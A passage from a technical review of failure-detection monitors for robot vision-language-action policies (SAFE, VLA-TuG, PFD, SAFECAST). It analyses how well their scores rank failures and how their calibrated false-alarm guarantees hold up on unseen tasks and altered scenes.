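| SimplerEnv, Google robot | Reproduction of π0 | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | Reproduction of π0 | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| Real Franka arm | π0-FAST | 10 | 3 | 30 successes, 30 failures |

They repeated each experiment with different tasks held out. They also released rollouts from a second real robot, a WidowX arm running OpenVLA.

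Gu and colleagues trained SAFE on 60% of the rollouts from seen tasks in LIBERO-10 and about two thirds of those in SimplerEnv. They used the remaining rollouts from seen tasks to choose settings such as the learning rate by ROC-AUC, to report results on seen tasks, and, using only the successes, to set the threshold. The results on seen tasks are therefore somewhat inflated. The unseen tasks played no part in these choices, so their results are a fairer test. No fresh rollouts from seen tasks were left for checking the false-alarm rate in matched conditions, so there is no baseline for the rates on unseen tasks.

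SAFE had a decent amount of calibration data by the standards of this field. OpenVLA succeeded in 54% of its LIBERO-10 rollouts, which left about 75 successes for setting the threshold in a typical split. π0 succeeded in 85%, so few test rollouts failed. Only about 22 of the 150 rollouts on three unseen tasks were failures, so ROC-AUC measured on a single split has a standard error of roughly 0.06.

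### How well the scores rank rollouts

The table gives ROC-AUC computed from the highest score in each rollout. For comparison, it includes a method that stores the activations from the training rollouts and does no further learning. Its score is the average cosine distance from the current activations to the nearest stored successes, minus their average cosine distance to the nearest stored failures.

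| | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen | Cosine distance, seen | Cosine distance, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.725 | 0.671 | 0.695 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.845 | 0.921 | 0.846 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.711 | 0.758 | 0.703 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.801 | 0.902 | 0.713 |
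| Average in simulation | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.773 | 0.587 | 0.802 | 0.595 |

In simulation, the probes' scores drop surprisingly little on unseen tasks, by an average of about 0.03 for SAFE-MLP and 0.05 for SAFE-LSTM. This is evidence that some signs of failure carry over from one task to another. The evidence that a learned probe beats plain distances is weaker. The three methods perform about equally on seen tasks, and SAFE's lead on unseen ones comes mostly from SimplerEnv, where each split held out a single task per robot and results varied widely between splits. On LIBERO-10 alone, both probes lead by only about 0.01 on average.

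The distance method does best on unseen tasks with π0-FAST, the policy with the clearest failure zone. If new failures land among old ones, looking up the nearest neighbours is enough. Two methods that compare several sampled plans narrowly beat both SAFE probes on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks: STAC with π0-FAST (0.853) and a measure of variation in gripper commands with π0 (0.752). But they need ten plans per step, which slows a large VLA considerably.

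On the real arm, SAFE-MLP drops from 0.868 to 0.642 on unseen tasks, which is still the best result there. A method that uses Euclidean distance came second with 0.603, but the standard deviation across splits was about 0.05 for both, so their order is uncertain.

Part of the difference between simulation and the real arm may come from the mix of rollouts. When an evaluation pools tasks of different difficulty, a score can rank rollouts well just by recognising the difficult tasks. Suppose the robot fails at 20% of attempts on one task and 80% on another. A score that is constant within each task and higher for the harder one can't distinguish failures from successes on the same task, yet its ROC-AUC over both tasks is 0.80. The Franka experiment removes this advantage because every task has 30 successes and 30 failures.

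It is unclear whether SAFE benefits from such a cue in simulation, but one result makes it plausible. At a target false-alarm rate of 15%, SAFE-MLP raised the alarm after the first step in 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO-10. By then the probe had received activations based on the opening camera images and the instruction, and the arm had hardly moved. A warning that the robot is about to attempt something it usually gets wrong is useful, but giving one is a different ability from detecting that a gripper is drifting off target.

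Rollout length also affects the results. On LIBERO-10, Gu and colleagues cut rollouts to a common length for each task. On the Franka arm, every rollout ran for a fixed time, even after the robot had finished, and in their examples the scores of successful rollouts stopped rising once the task was done. The final totals therefore partly reflect whether the robot has finished or is still trying. This improves the ranking but comes too late to prevent a failure, so even 0.642 may overstate how well the monitor gives early warning.

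### A good ranking and a broken promise

SAFE sets its threshold with the same kind of time-varying band as FAIL-Detect. Its guarantee covers new rollouts of the seen tasks but not new tasks. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't be used to measure how far the false-alarm rate departs from its target on a new task.

Gu and colleagues checked the chosen thresholds separately. For each target α, they plotted the share of successful rollouts on unseen tasks that raised no alarm, which should be at least 1 − α. SAFE's share stayed close to 1 − α for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and for SimplerEnv. It fell below 1 − α for π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO-10 and for the Franka arm, which means that SAFE raised false alarms on more successful rollouts than the target allowed. No other method stayed close to 1 − α on every benchmark either. The curves come from one random split, and the paper gives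 no figures for the excess false alarms. With 75 successful rollouts for calibration, the false-alarm rate at a 10% target has a standard deviation of at least 3 percentage points, so some of the smaller departures could be chance.

Better ranking on unseen tasks did not guarantee that a monitor met its false-alarm target. On LIBERO-10, π0-FAST had some of the best ROC-AUCs on unseen tasks, between 0.80 and 0.85, but missed its target. OpenVLA roughly met its target on the same tasks with a ROC-AUC of only about 0.73.

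The kitchen example from the first section shows how this can happen. Suppose the threshold stays at 1.28, the value set for 10% false alarms, while all scores are 1 higher on one new task and 1 lower on another. Within each task, failures outscore successes as reliably as before, with a ROC-AUC of 0.98, and the ROC-AUC is still 0.93 when the two tasks are pooled. But the alarm interrupts 39% of successes on the first task and 1% on the second, an average of 20%, and it misses 24% of failures on the second.

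A new task can shift the failure scores for many reasons, one of which tends to raise the scores of successful attempts. SAFE's probe was trained on the seen tasks, so it has learned what success looks like in each of them. An equally good attempt at a new task will often get a higher failure score. Training and calibration rollouts are kept separate for a similar reason, but that separation doesn't solve this problem. Calibrating on fresh rollouts of the seen tasks corrects for the probe having memorised particular attempts, but not for its familiarity with the tasks themselves.

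To get a guarantee for new tasks, an engineer would have to calibrate on tasks that the probe never trained on. If those tasks and the new one were random draws from the same population, one successful rollout from each would give exchangeable scores, and the usual counting argument would apply with tasks in place of rollouts. A 10% target would then require at least nine calibration tasks in addition to the training tasks, but LIBERO-10 has only ten tasks in total. More rollouts per task can't make up for too few tasks, and the guarantee would still be an average over tasks.

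Using the band across many tasks creates another problem. The Franka tasks have time limits between 200 and 500 steps, so at step 150 one robot may have almost finished closing a drawer while another is still reaching for its second object. The band's limit at that step reflects a mixture of stages from the seen tasks, and a new task may not match that mixture at any point. SAFE-MLP's running total adds to the problem, as STAC's does when a robot slows down.

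Later tests at calibrated thresholds gave erratic results on unseen tasks. Park and colleagues ran SAFE on a real xArm 6 with two groups of tasks and averaged the results over target rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. On cube tasks, the balanced accuracy of SAFE-MLP fell from 99% on seen tasks to 80% on unseen ones, while on kitchen tasks it rose from 78% to 88%. The balanced accuracy of SAFE-LSTM hardly changed on the cube tasks but fell from 85% to 60% on the kitchen tasks. These figures don't show whether false alarms or missed failures caused the drops. Podolinsky and colleagues counted target violations directly and found that ordinary conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target on unseen tasks in at most 21% of runs.

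### New to the monitor, familiar to the policy

The unseen tasks in LIBERO-10 were new only to the monitor, because the policies had already learned from LIBERO's own demonstrations. SAFE is motivated by cases where a VLA receives an instruction it wasn't trained on, so the task is new to both the policy and the monitor. The Franka experiment comes closer to this. Its policy had learned from DROID, a large collection of demonstrations, and Gu and colleagues recorded no demonstrations of their thirteen tasks. That may be another reason why the ranking on the real arm was so much worse.

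In every setting, seen and unseen tasks also shared the robot, the policy and the camera arrangement. Holding out tasks therefore gives little evidence of how well the monitor works when someone moves a camera or the light changes. Mahato and Ren found that such changes can matter a great deal. With the same policy and the same ten tasks, their probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.972 when a rectangle hid part of the camera image, as in training, but only 0.689 on failed rollouts in which the image jittered instead.

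Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how well SAFE would transfer from simulation to a real robot, or from one robot to another. Their experiments could not test either kind of transfer, because they trained and calibrated each probe in the setting where they used it. Even the two simulated robots in SimplerEnv needed separate probes, because each ran its own version of the policy, which had its own activations. A probe trained in simulation would work on a real robot only if the robot ran the same policy and its camera images produced activations similar to those from simulated images.

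## VLA-TuG: how far promised error rates slip on new tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues measured how far false-alarm rates exceed their targets on new tasks, which SAFE's published curves do not show. They trained a probe called VLA-TuG, set its threshold in three ways at seven target rates, and counted false alarms on familiar and new tasks in simulation. With a 20% target, a constant conformal threshold gave a false-alarm rate of 19.2% on familiar tasks and 37.2% on new ones. A more cautious method, Learn-then-Test, averaged below 20% on both, but it returned a threshold in only half of the runs. Most of its apparent robustness seems to come from starting with a higher threshold.

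### Training on the run-up to a failure

VLA-TuG is a network with memory, like SAFE-LSTM. Its input is the policy's activations, averaged separately over each camera image and the instruction. A second output gives the likely type of failure, such as a missed grasp.

VLA-TuG differs from SAFE mainly in which steps of a failed rollout it labels as failure during training. SAFE labels all of them as failure, while VLA-TuG labels only those up to the failure onset and leaves out the rest. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that a probe trained on activations recorded after a mug has fallen learns to recognise a fallen mug, while an early warning depends on signs that come before the fall. They also don't label the later steps as successes, since those steps belong to a failed attempt.

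Podolinsky and colleagues tested the probe on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) with five levels of difficulty, each adding changes to the one before. They used the first three levels. The first moves objects slightly, the second moves them further, and the third also swaps targets with other objects and adds clutter. They recorded ten rollouts of each of 218 tasks with GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia. It failed in 1,258 of the 2,180 rollouts, and in 37% of those failures it went for the wrong object.

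They then held tasks out from training and calibration in three ways:

- *New tasks:* 43 individual tasks, although similar ones could remain in training.
- *New combinations:* 56 tasks whose mix of skill, object type, spatial relation, landmark and number of steps did not occur in training, although each element did.
- *New skills:* every task that used one of eight skills, such as pushing a button or stacking objects. They repeated this for each skill, holding out between 9 and 59 tasks.

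VLA-TuG measures early detection by plotting the share of failures caught by the onset against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The score is the area under this curve up to a 40% false-alarm rate, scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 100. A monitor that raised the alarm at the first step of randomly chosen rollouts would score 20.

| Early-detection area on held-out tasks | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
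|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG, labels up to the onset | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Same network, every step labelled failure | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Same network, only the last 2.4 seconds before the onset | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Same network, those 2.4 seconds and everything after | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 30.6 | 22.3 | 15.9 |

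VLA-TuG scores 67 to 68 on familiar tasks, so it loses much of its advantage over chance on new ones. The Mahalanobis method, which compares each step's distance to earlier failures and successes and adjusts for their spread, does even worse. In the new-skills experiment, it has the best score on familiar tasks, 71.2, but falls below the random monitor on unseen skills.

The new labels clearly help VLA-TuG's own network, but they can't be the whole reason it leads SAFE. SAFE-LSTM labels every step of a failed rollout as failure, and it beats VLA-TuG's network trained with the same kind of labels in all three columns. The two systems also differ in their loss functions and tuning. VLA-TuG has no lead over SAFE on individual new tasks.

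Labelling the whole run-up works better than labelling the last 2.4 seconds, which is also odd because the trouble should be easiest to see then. This may be because the measure gives full credit for an alarm at the first step, so a probe can score well by detecting scenes where the policy usually picks the wrong object, without tracking the arm's motion.

The commercial AI model that labelled the videos also supplied the onset times, which Podolinsky and colleagues used both to train the probe and to judge whether alarms were early. When they moved every onset one or two seconds later and rescored the same alarms, VLA-TuG kept its rank on LIBERO-X.

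### Testing thresholds with Learn-then-Test

Podolinsky and colleagues wanted to limit both missed failures and false alarms, so they used a method that *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced for image recognition and other prediction problems. The method runs a hypothesis test on each candidate threshold, starting from the assumption that the threshold lets an error rate exceed its target. The engineer accepts the threshold only if the calibration data strongly contradict that assumption.

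For VLA-TuG, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a ceiling α for the false-alarm rate, a floor β for the early-detection rate, and an accepted risk of error δ, here 10%.
2. For each of 181 candidate thresholds, count the calibration successes that raise an alarm (a) and the calibration failures that raise none by the onset (m).
3. Compute how likely such low counts would be if the threshold only just broke its targets. With n_s successes and n_f failures, the two p-values are P(Bin(n_s, α) ≤ a) and P(Bin(n_f, 1−β) ≤ m), where Bin(n, p) is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.
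4. Keep the larger p-value, so that a threshold passes only with good evidence on both targets.
5. Start at 40 points spread over the candidates. From each, move to higher thresholds and accept them as long as the p-value is at most δ/40, or 0.0025. Stop at the first one that fails.
6. From the accepted thresholds, take the one that catches the most calibration failures early. If there are none, return no threshold. This is called *abstention*.

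The strict limit in step 5 reduces the chance of accepting a bad threshold by luck. If an engineer tested 181 thresholds separately at the 10% level, some bad ones would probably pass. This risk doesn't build up within a single walk, because the walk stops at the first failed test. It can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes by luck, so a single walk could use the full 10%. But low thresholds cause too many false alarms and high ones miss too many failures, so the acceptable range is somewhere in the middle, and an engineer can't know in advance where to start the walk. The procedure therefore uses forty walks, and because any of them could accept a bad threshold by luck, each gets a fortieth of the 10%.

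If the calibration rollouts are independent draws from the conditions of use, there is at least a 90% chance that every accepted threshold meets both targets. This guarantee is stronger than the conformal one, which Angelopoulos and Bates stress holds only on average over calibration sets.

### Promised and measured false-alarm rates

The main comparison has 14 runs: three with new tasks, three with new combinations, and one for each of the eight held-out skills. Each run used 66 to 90 successful rollouts and 92 to 120 failed ones for calibration, and about as many other rollouts of familiar tasks to check the result. The table gives average false-alarm rates for Learn-then-Test, the constant conformal threshold, and the time-varying band used by SAFE. The Learn-then-Test averages cover only the runs in which that method returned a threshold.

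| Target | Constant, familiar | Constant, new | Band, familiar | Band, new | Learn-then-Test, familiar | Learn-then-Test, new | Runs with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 9.8% | 14.9% | – | – | 0 of 14 |
| 15% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 13.2% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 7 of 14 |
| 20% | 19.2% | 37.2% | 18.0% | 30.7% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 7 of 14 |
| 25% | 25.1% | 48.7% | 22.7% | 42.5% | 12.4% | 22.7% | 8 of 14 |
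| 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% | 27.8% | 54.1% | 15.2% | 24.5% | 7 of 14 |
| 40% | 37.6% | 69.8% | 38.7% | 74.0% | 24.1% | 43.3% | 10 of 14 |
| 50% | 46.1% | 79.2% | 49.0% | 83.1% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 10 of 14 |

On familiar tasks, both conformal methods come close to their targets, as they should. On new tasks, the constant threshold produces 1.5 to 2 times as many false alarms as intended. An increase is to be expected, since the probe's only examples of success come from its training tasks.

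Recalibrating on the new tasks would solve only part of the problem. On familiar tasks, the constant threshold for the 20% target catches 73% of failures early. On new tasks it catches 62%, with a false alarm rate of 37%. Raising the threshold until that rate fell to 20% would reduce early detection on new tasks to about 42%, based on interpolation between the results for the 10% and 15% targets. So on new tasks the threshold is misplaced, and the score also separates success from failure less well.

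The false-alarm rate on new tasks also varies widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points at the 20% target. The 14 runs contain only ten distinct sets of new tasks, because the three runs with new tasks all held out the same set, and the three with new combinations shared another. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore describe their percentages of runs as trends rather than precise rates.

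### Why Learn-then-Test holds up better

Podolinsky and colleagues focus most on how often each method met its target error rates, and they write that existing methods "can give a false sense of safety". On familiar tasks, Learn-then-Test met both targets in every run where it returned a threshold, while the constant conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57 to 71% of runs.

A conformal threshold can be expected to miss its target in many individual runs, even when nothing has changed. If it is calibrated on 80 successes with a 20% target and checked on 80 more from the same source, the observed false-alarm rate will be at or below 20% in about 58% of such experiments. The constant threshold met its target in 8 of 14 runs, or 57%, at every target from 10 to 30%. These misses reflect small samples and a guarantee that holds only on average.

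On new tasks, the methods often missed their targets. The constant threshold met its target in half of the runs at 10%, but in at most 21% of runs at targets of 15% and above. The time-varying band met the 15% target in 29% of runs. Learn-then-Test met its false-alarm ceiling in 40 to 86% of the runs where it produced a threshold. At the 20% target, it produced a threshold in seven runs, meeting the false-alarm ceiling in five and the early-detection floor in four.

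Some of this may come from Learn-then-Test's stricter starting point. With 80 successes and a 20% ceiling, it accepts a threshold only if at most 6 of the 80 (7.5%) set off the alarm, while the conformal threshold allows 15. Learn-then-Test at a 20% target should therefore behave like a conformal threshold with a target of about 10%. Pairing targets that gave similar false-alarm rates on familiar tasks allows a direct check from the published figures.

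| | False alarms, familiar | False alarms, new | Caught early, familiar | Caught early, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant conformal, 10% target | 9.3% | 15.6% | 53.4% | 35.3% |
| Learn-then-Test, 20% target | 10.4% | 15.5% | 58.1% | 37.0% |
| Constant conformal, 15% target | 14.2% | 25.8% | 64.8% | 50.7% |
| Learn-then-Test, 30% target | 15.2% | 24.5% | 68.2% | 50.6% |
| Constant conformal, 30% target | 28.6% | 56.9% | 83.1% | 77.3% |
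| Learn-then-Test, 50% target | 31.1% | 59.2% | 84.5% | 77.6% |

Within each pair, the two methods behave almost identically on new tasks. Learn-then-Test is not especially resistant to the shift. Its actual false-alarm rate starts below the promised rate, but the shift uses up that margin. At the 40% and 50% targets, the margin is too small, and its average false-alarm rate on new tasks exceeds the target.

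The margin is also designed to allow for sampling error, not for a shift to new tasks, so it shrinks as calibration data accumulate. With 1,000 successes instead of 80, the same procedure would accept thresholds with false-alarm rates of up to about 16% on the calibration set. Judging by the table, these thresholds would produce well over 20% false alarms on new tasks. Collecting more rollouts of familiar tasks would therefore reduce protection on unfamiliar ones, even though it makes the threshold more precise. An engineer who wants an allowance for new tasks would do better to set it explicitly, for example by choosing a 10% target when 20% is tolerable.

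The comparison also favours Learn-then-Test because its figures come only from runs in which the probe did well on the calibration data, while those for the conformal methods include every run. A fairer test would have compared all three methods on the same seven to ten runs.

### What an abstention means

Learn-then-Test can return no threshold, which is useful in principle because the engineer learns before deployment that there is no good evidence for the requested rates. Podolinsky and colleagues interpret such an abstention as a sign that the model can't support those rates. A conformal method always sets a threshold if there are enough successes, however poor the probe.

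An empty row can also mean that there are too few rollouts. With a 10% ceiling and 80 successes, a threshold passes only if it sets off at most one false alarm in calibration. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would pass only about 9% of the time, so the empty row at 10% is weak evidence about the probe. The experiments in *Learn then Test* used calibration sets of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 examples, while VLA-TuG's had about 200.

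The share of runs with a threshold also depends on the early-detection floor, and Podolinsky and colleagues chose the floors after looking at the results. For each false-alarm target, they report the highest floor that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the runs. The floors range from 15% early detection at the 15% target to 65% at the 50% target, with a floor of 35% at the 20% target. The figure of seven of 14 therefore largely results from this rule. A lower floor might have produced more thresholds, each with a weaker guarantee.

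### How likely is an alarm to be right?

With a limit on both kinds of error, an engineer can also work out how much an alarm should be trusted. Let π be the share of rollouts that fail. Out of all rollouts, a share π·TPR fail and set off the alarm, where TPR is the detection rate. A share (1−π)·FPR succeed and set it off anyway, where FPR is the false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

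P(failure | alarm) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR).

This number grows with the detection rate and shrinks as false alarms increase, so putting in the worst values that the targets allow gives a lower bound:

P(failure | alarm) ≥ π·β / (π·β + (1−π)·α).

The bound is conservative because β counts only early detections, although late alarms on failed rollouts are also correct. An ordinary conformal threshold gives no such bound because its detection rate could be zero.

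At the 20% ceiling and 35% floor, Podolinsky and colleagues report a bound of 71%. The bound is this high largely because the policy fails about 58% of the time on LIBERO-X. With a more reliable robot, the same two targets would give a much lower bound. LIBERO-X is hard by design, and an earlier version of GR00T, tested by Wang and colleagues, succeeded in only 43%, 33% and 19% of rollouts on the three levels used here.

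| Share of rollouts that fail | Guaranteed chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 58% | 71% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 5% | 8% |

The failure rate is also the right baseline, because if the alarm picked rollouts at random, 58% of alarms on LIBERO-X would be right. The bound equals the failure rate whenever α and β are equal, as they are at the 15% target, so the 58.1% reported there guarantees no better precision than random alarms. The measured figures are much better than the bounds. At the 20% target, 90% of alarms were right on familiar tasks and 81% on new ones. If the robot failed only one time in ten, the same error rates could lower those figures to about 38% and 21%.

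On new tasks the bound can fail because both the error rates and the failure rate may change. For targets up to 30%, it held in every run with a threshold. It held in eight of ten at 40% and seven of ten at 50%. Using the new tasks' actual failure rate eliminated both misses at 40% but increased them from three to four at 50%. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest updating the failure rate during deployment, but that would not correct for the change in error rates.

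### The physical robot

The Kinova experiment had too little data to certify these guarantees reliably. Its 399 rollouts left only 12 to 14 calibration successes per run, and Learn-then-Test could not certify a false-alarm ceiling together with any early-detection floor in even half of the runs. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore report no calibrated results for the arm.

This is unsurprising because, if none of 13 successes sets off the alarm, the p-value for a ceiling α is (1−α)¹³, which is 0.0025 or less only when α is at least 37%. Even a threshold with no false alarms in calibration could not be certified for a lower ceiling. The conformal method can use a target of about 7% only because it guarantees an average false-alarm rate.

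The failure scores can still be compared without a threshold. VLA-TuG's early-detection area was 47.6 on familiar tasks and 25.8 on the one task held out in each run. The held-out score is not far above the 20 that a monitor gets by guessing at the first step. SAFE-LSTM scored 25.1 on held-out tasks, and it overtook VLA-TuG when the failure onsets were moved one second later. The standard deviation across splits was about 12 points for VLA-TuG and 19 for SAFE-LSTM, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

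As in SAFE's LIBERO-10 experiments, the held-out task was new to the monitor but not to the policy. Podolinsky and colleagues had trained the policy on 510 demonstrations covering all eight tasks.

The VLA-TuG paper also demonstrates a use for the alarm on the mushroom task. When the score crossed the threshold, the system paused the policy and the gripper moved towards the mushroom. The policy then resumed and grasped it. The paper presents this as an illustration and does not measure how often such corrections work.

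### The same task in a changed scene

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes PFD, a monitor tested on the same tasks in changed scenes, whereas VLA-TuG was tested on changed tasks. PFD needs no probe. It runs the original policy, which controls the robot, alongside four copies with small random changes to some of their weights. All five get the same images, instruction and random noise. The failure score is the variance of their planned movements, averaged over the plan and then over the last five plans. The idea is that training constrains the policy's behaviour in familiar situations, so the five versions still agree there but disagree more in unfamiliar ones.

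The scenes come from *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which altered LIBERO's tasks in controlled ways. VLAs that succeeded in over 90% of the original tasks failed almost completely when objects started in other places. Some reached for the spot where an object had been during training, even when the scene no longer contained it, and carried on as usual when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

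For each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, the PFD experiments set a constant threshold using 50 successful rollouts in unaltered scenes. With a 5% target error rate, the threshold was the second-highest of the 50 scores. The experiments then applied the same threshold to scenes with moved objects, new surroundings or objects of a different colour, texture or size, testing 500 rollouts in each of twelve altered groups. A constant threshold avoids the timing errors that occur when a time-varying threshold is used with a slower robot.

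| Change to the scene | Policy's success rate | ROC-AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects moved | 11–44% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| New surroundings | 42–76% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Objects look different | 67–98% | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.87 | 0.76 |

PFD had the best averages of the five methods tested. The method most similar in design, which draws five plans from the unaltered policy, had an ROC-AUC of 0.81 and a balanced accuracy of 0.71. Methods that measure unfamiliarity had the same trouble as in earlier experiments. When one group of tasks was set in new surroundings, two of these methods raised their alarms at the first planning step on average and had a balanced accuracy of 0.51, which suggests that they flagged nearly every rollout.

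These results don't show how far the false-alarm rate moved from the promised 5%. Balanced accuracy depends only on the sum of the false-alarm rate and the share of failures missed, and an average of 0.76 means the two add up to 48 percentage points. PFD may have kept to 5% false alarms and missed 43% of failures, or it may have caught 95% of failures and interrupted 43% of successful runs.

A test on a physical arm narrows PFD's false-alarm rate to four possible values. The threshold came from 20 successful attempts to put a green cup in a box, and the test used a black cup, with 30 successes and 20 failures. PFD's balanced accuracy was 0.825. Only four outcomes give exactly that figure: 0, 3, 6 or 9 false alarms among the successes, with 13, 15, 17 or 19 of the failures caught, respectively. The false-alarm rate was therefore 0, 10, 20 or 30%, against a target of 5%. The best monitor, with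 a balanced accuracy of 0.908, was one of the unfamiliarity methods that had done poorly in simulation. Unfamiliarity may have been a better guide to failure here, with one task and one changed object, than it was across LIBERO-PRO's many scenes.

PFD needs no failures to set its threshold, but choosing the size of its weight changes did require some. That size was chosen using unaltered LIBERO tasks in simulation, and using 20 successes and 10 failures with the green cup on the real arm. For the same type of policy, the best value was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the arm, where 0.3 pushed the ROC-AUC below chance. Using the simulation value on the arm would probably have ruined the score, whatever the threshold.

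## SAFECAST: adding altered scenes and instructions

The PFD experiments set a threshold in unaltered scenes and applied it in altered ones. An engineer who expects clutter or reworded instructions could instead record some rollouts under those conditions beforehand. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) did this with SAFE's probe, using the altered rollouts to train it, set its threshold, or both. With π0 in simulation, doing both cut the false alarm rate at a 10% target from about 27% to 13%, judging by the published F1 scores. On a real arm running π0, every version of the monitor had a lower F1 than an alarm that always goes off.

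### Contrast sets

Rajaprakash and colleagues call their altered rollouts a *contrast set*, a term from language processing. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to test questions in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, usually so that the right answer changed. One item asks whether a sentence about two chow dogs face to face is true of a picture. Changing "dogs" to "cats" makes the sentence false, but a model that relied on some shortcut will often still answer "true". Accuracy on the edited questions fell by as much as 25%. Gardner and colleagues kept the edits out of training, where a model could have learned new shortcuts from them.

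Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024), in *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, applied the idea to robots, mainly to get more tests from each scene a person has to set up. They changed either the scene or the instruction, and distinguished changes that should alter the robot's behaviour from those that shouldn't. In a simulated block-pushing task, they changed an instruction from pushing the block right to pushing it left, and the policy still pushed it right.

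SAFECAST, which Anwar and Thomason also worked on, instead uses contrast sets for training and calibration. Nearly all of its changes leave the task the same. Adding a toy beside the bowl, for example, doesn't determine whether the attempt succeeds, so the policy has to run again before anyone can label the result.

### Making the altered rollouts

The simulated rollouts come from LIBERO-Spatial, ten tasks in which an arm moves a black bowl from various places to a plate. In one task, the bowl starts on a ramekin.

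1. Add an object that the instruction doesn't mention and that doesn't block the arm's usual path. Alternatively, leave the scene alone and replace the instruction with one of three paraphrases written by ChatGPT, such as one that begins "grab the black bowl sitting on top of the ramekin".
2. Run the unchanged policy under the new condition. It may move differently from before, so the old recording can't stand in for the new one.
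3. Label the rollout a success if the bowl ends up on the plate and a failure otherwise.
4. If the rollout is meant for training, compare the gripper's path with those already accepted for the same task and outcome, and discard it if it is too similar to any of them.

The comparison in step 4 uses dynamic time warping, which matches two paths while ignoring differences in timing. For example, if an accepted path passes through 0, 5, 10 and 10 cm along one axis and a new one passes through 0, 0, 5 and 10 cm, they are 2.5 cm apart on average when compared step by step. Dynamic time warping can match one step to several, so it pairs both of the new path's zeros with the old path's single zero, then 5 with 5 and 10 with 10. The distance is zero because the paths differ only in when the arm pauses. SAFECAST shifts every path to start at the origin, divides the total distance by the number of matched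 pairs, and rejects the rollout if the result is below 0.02 (2 cm if positions are in metres).

This filter keeps near-copies from filling up a training set, but it does not use the camera images. If the arm takes the same path past a mug as it took past a toy, the filter discards the second rollout, even though the policy's activations may differ. Rajaprakash and colleagues describe the filter only for training data. Applying it to calibration data would do harm by removing typical successes and keeping unusual ones.

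The table lists the recorded rollouts, with successes before failures. (A second tally in the paper, by kind of change, gives different totals for several of these sets.)

| | Training, unaltered | Training, altered | Calibration, unaltered | Calibration, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 436 / 16 | 72 / 15 | 45 / 5 | 53 / 37 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 369 / 81 | 144 / 112 | 42 / 8 | 23 / 94 |
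| Real arm, π0 | 17 / 27 | 6 / 26 | 14 / 28 | 9 / 21 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 25 / 22 | 13 / 18 | 19 / 19 | 12 / 20 |

Altering scenes is an efficient way to collect failures. π0 failed in only 21 of its 502 unaltered simulated rollouts, so collecting another 15 failures that way would have taken about 360 more rollouts. The altered rollouts nearly doubled the number of failures available to train π0's probe, both in simulation and on the real arm, but no experiment added the same number of failures from unaltered rollouts. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from having more failures to learn from.

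The threshold is calculated only from successful rollouts. On the real arm, the unaltered calibration sets contain 14 and 19 successes, and adding the altered rollouts raises the totals to 23 and 31. The experiments include targets as low as 2%, which require at least 49 successes. With 14 successes, a properly corrected threshold for that target would be infinite and the F1 would be zero. The reported F1 is 0.148, so the threshold was finite and did not guarantee the 2% target, even for unaltered scenes.

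### The test conditions

The simulated tests use LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built by altering LIBERO's forty tasks in seven ways. They moved the camera, changed the arm's starting pose, rewrote the instruction, changed the lighting, replaced the background textures, degraded the image with blur or fog, or rearranged the objects, either by adding distractors from a pool of 416 objects or by moving the target. From 14,000 candidate tasks, they removed those that all or most of their test policies solved, which left 10,030. The benchmark is therefore harder than a random sample of such changes.

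Rajaprakash and colleagues tested each monitor on 2,406 LIBERO-Plus rollouts per policy. These probably cover almost every altered version of the bowl tasks once, since *RoboSeed* (2026) counts 2,402 of them. π0 succeeded in 64.3% of the rollouts and OpenVLA in 28.8%. The rollouts test the monitors on seen tasks in new scenes, whereas the unseen tasks in the SAFE experiments had ordinary scenes.

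The real arm is a Franka that puts cubes and markers into a bowl. The released version of π0 never succeeded on it, so Rajaprakash and colleagues retrained the policy on 20 demonstrations. π0-FAST sometimes succeeded without retraining. For the contrast sets, the researchers added a plush toy or a marker, changed the background, reworded instructions, and often changed scene and wording together. The tests added new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions of the arm, though a few contrast-set rollouts also had new objects or tasks.

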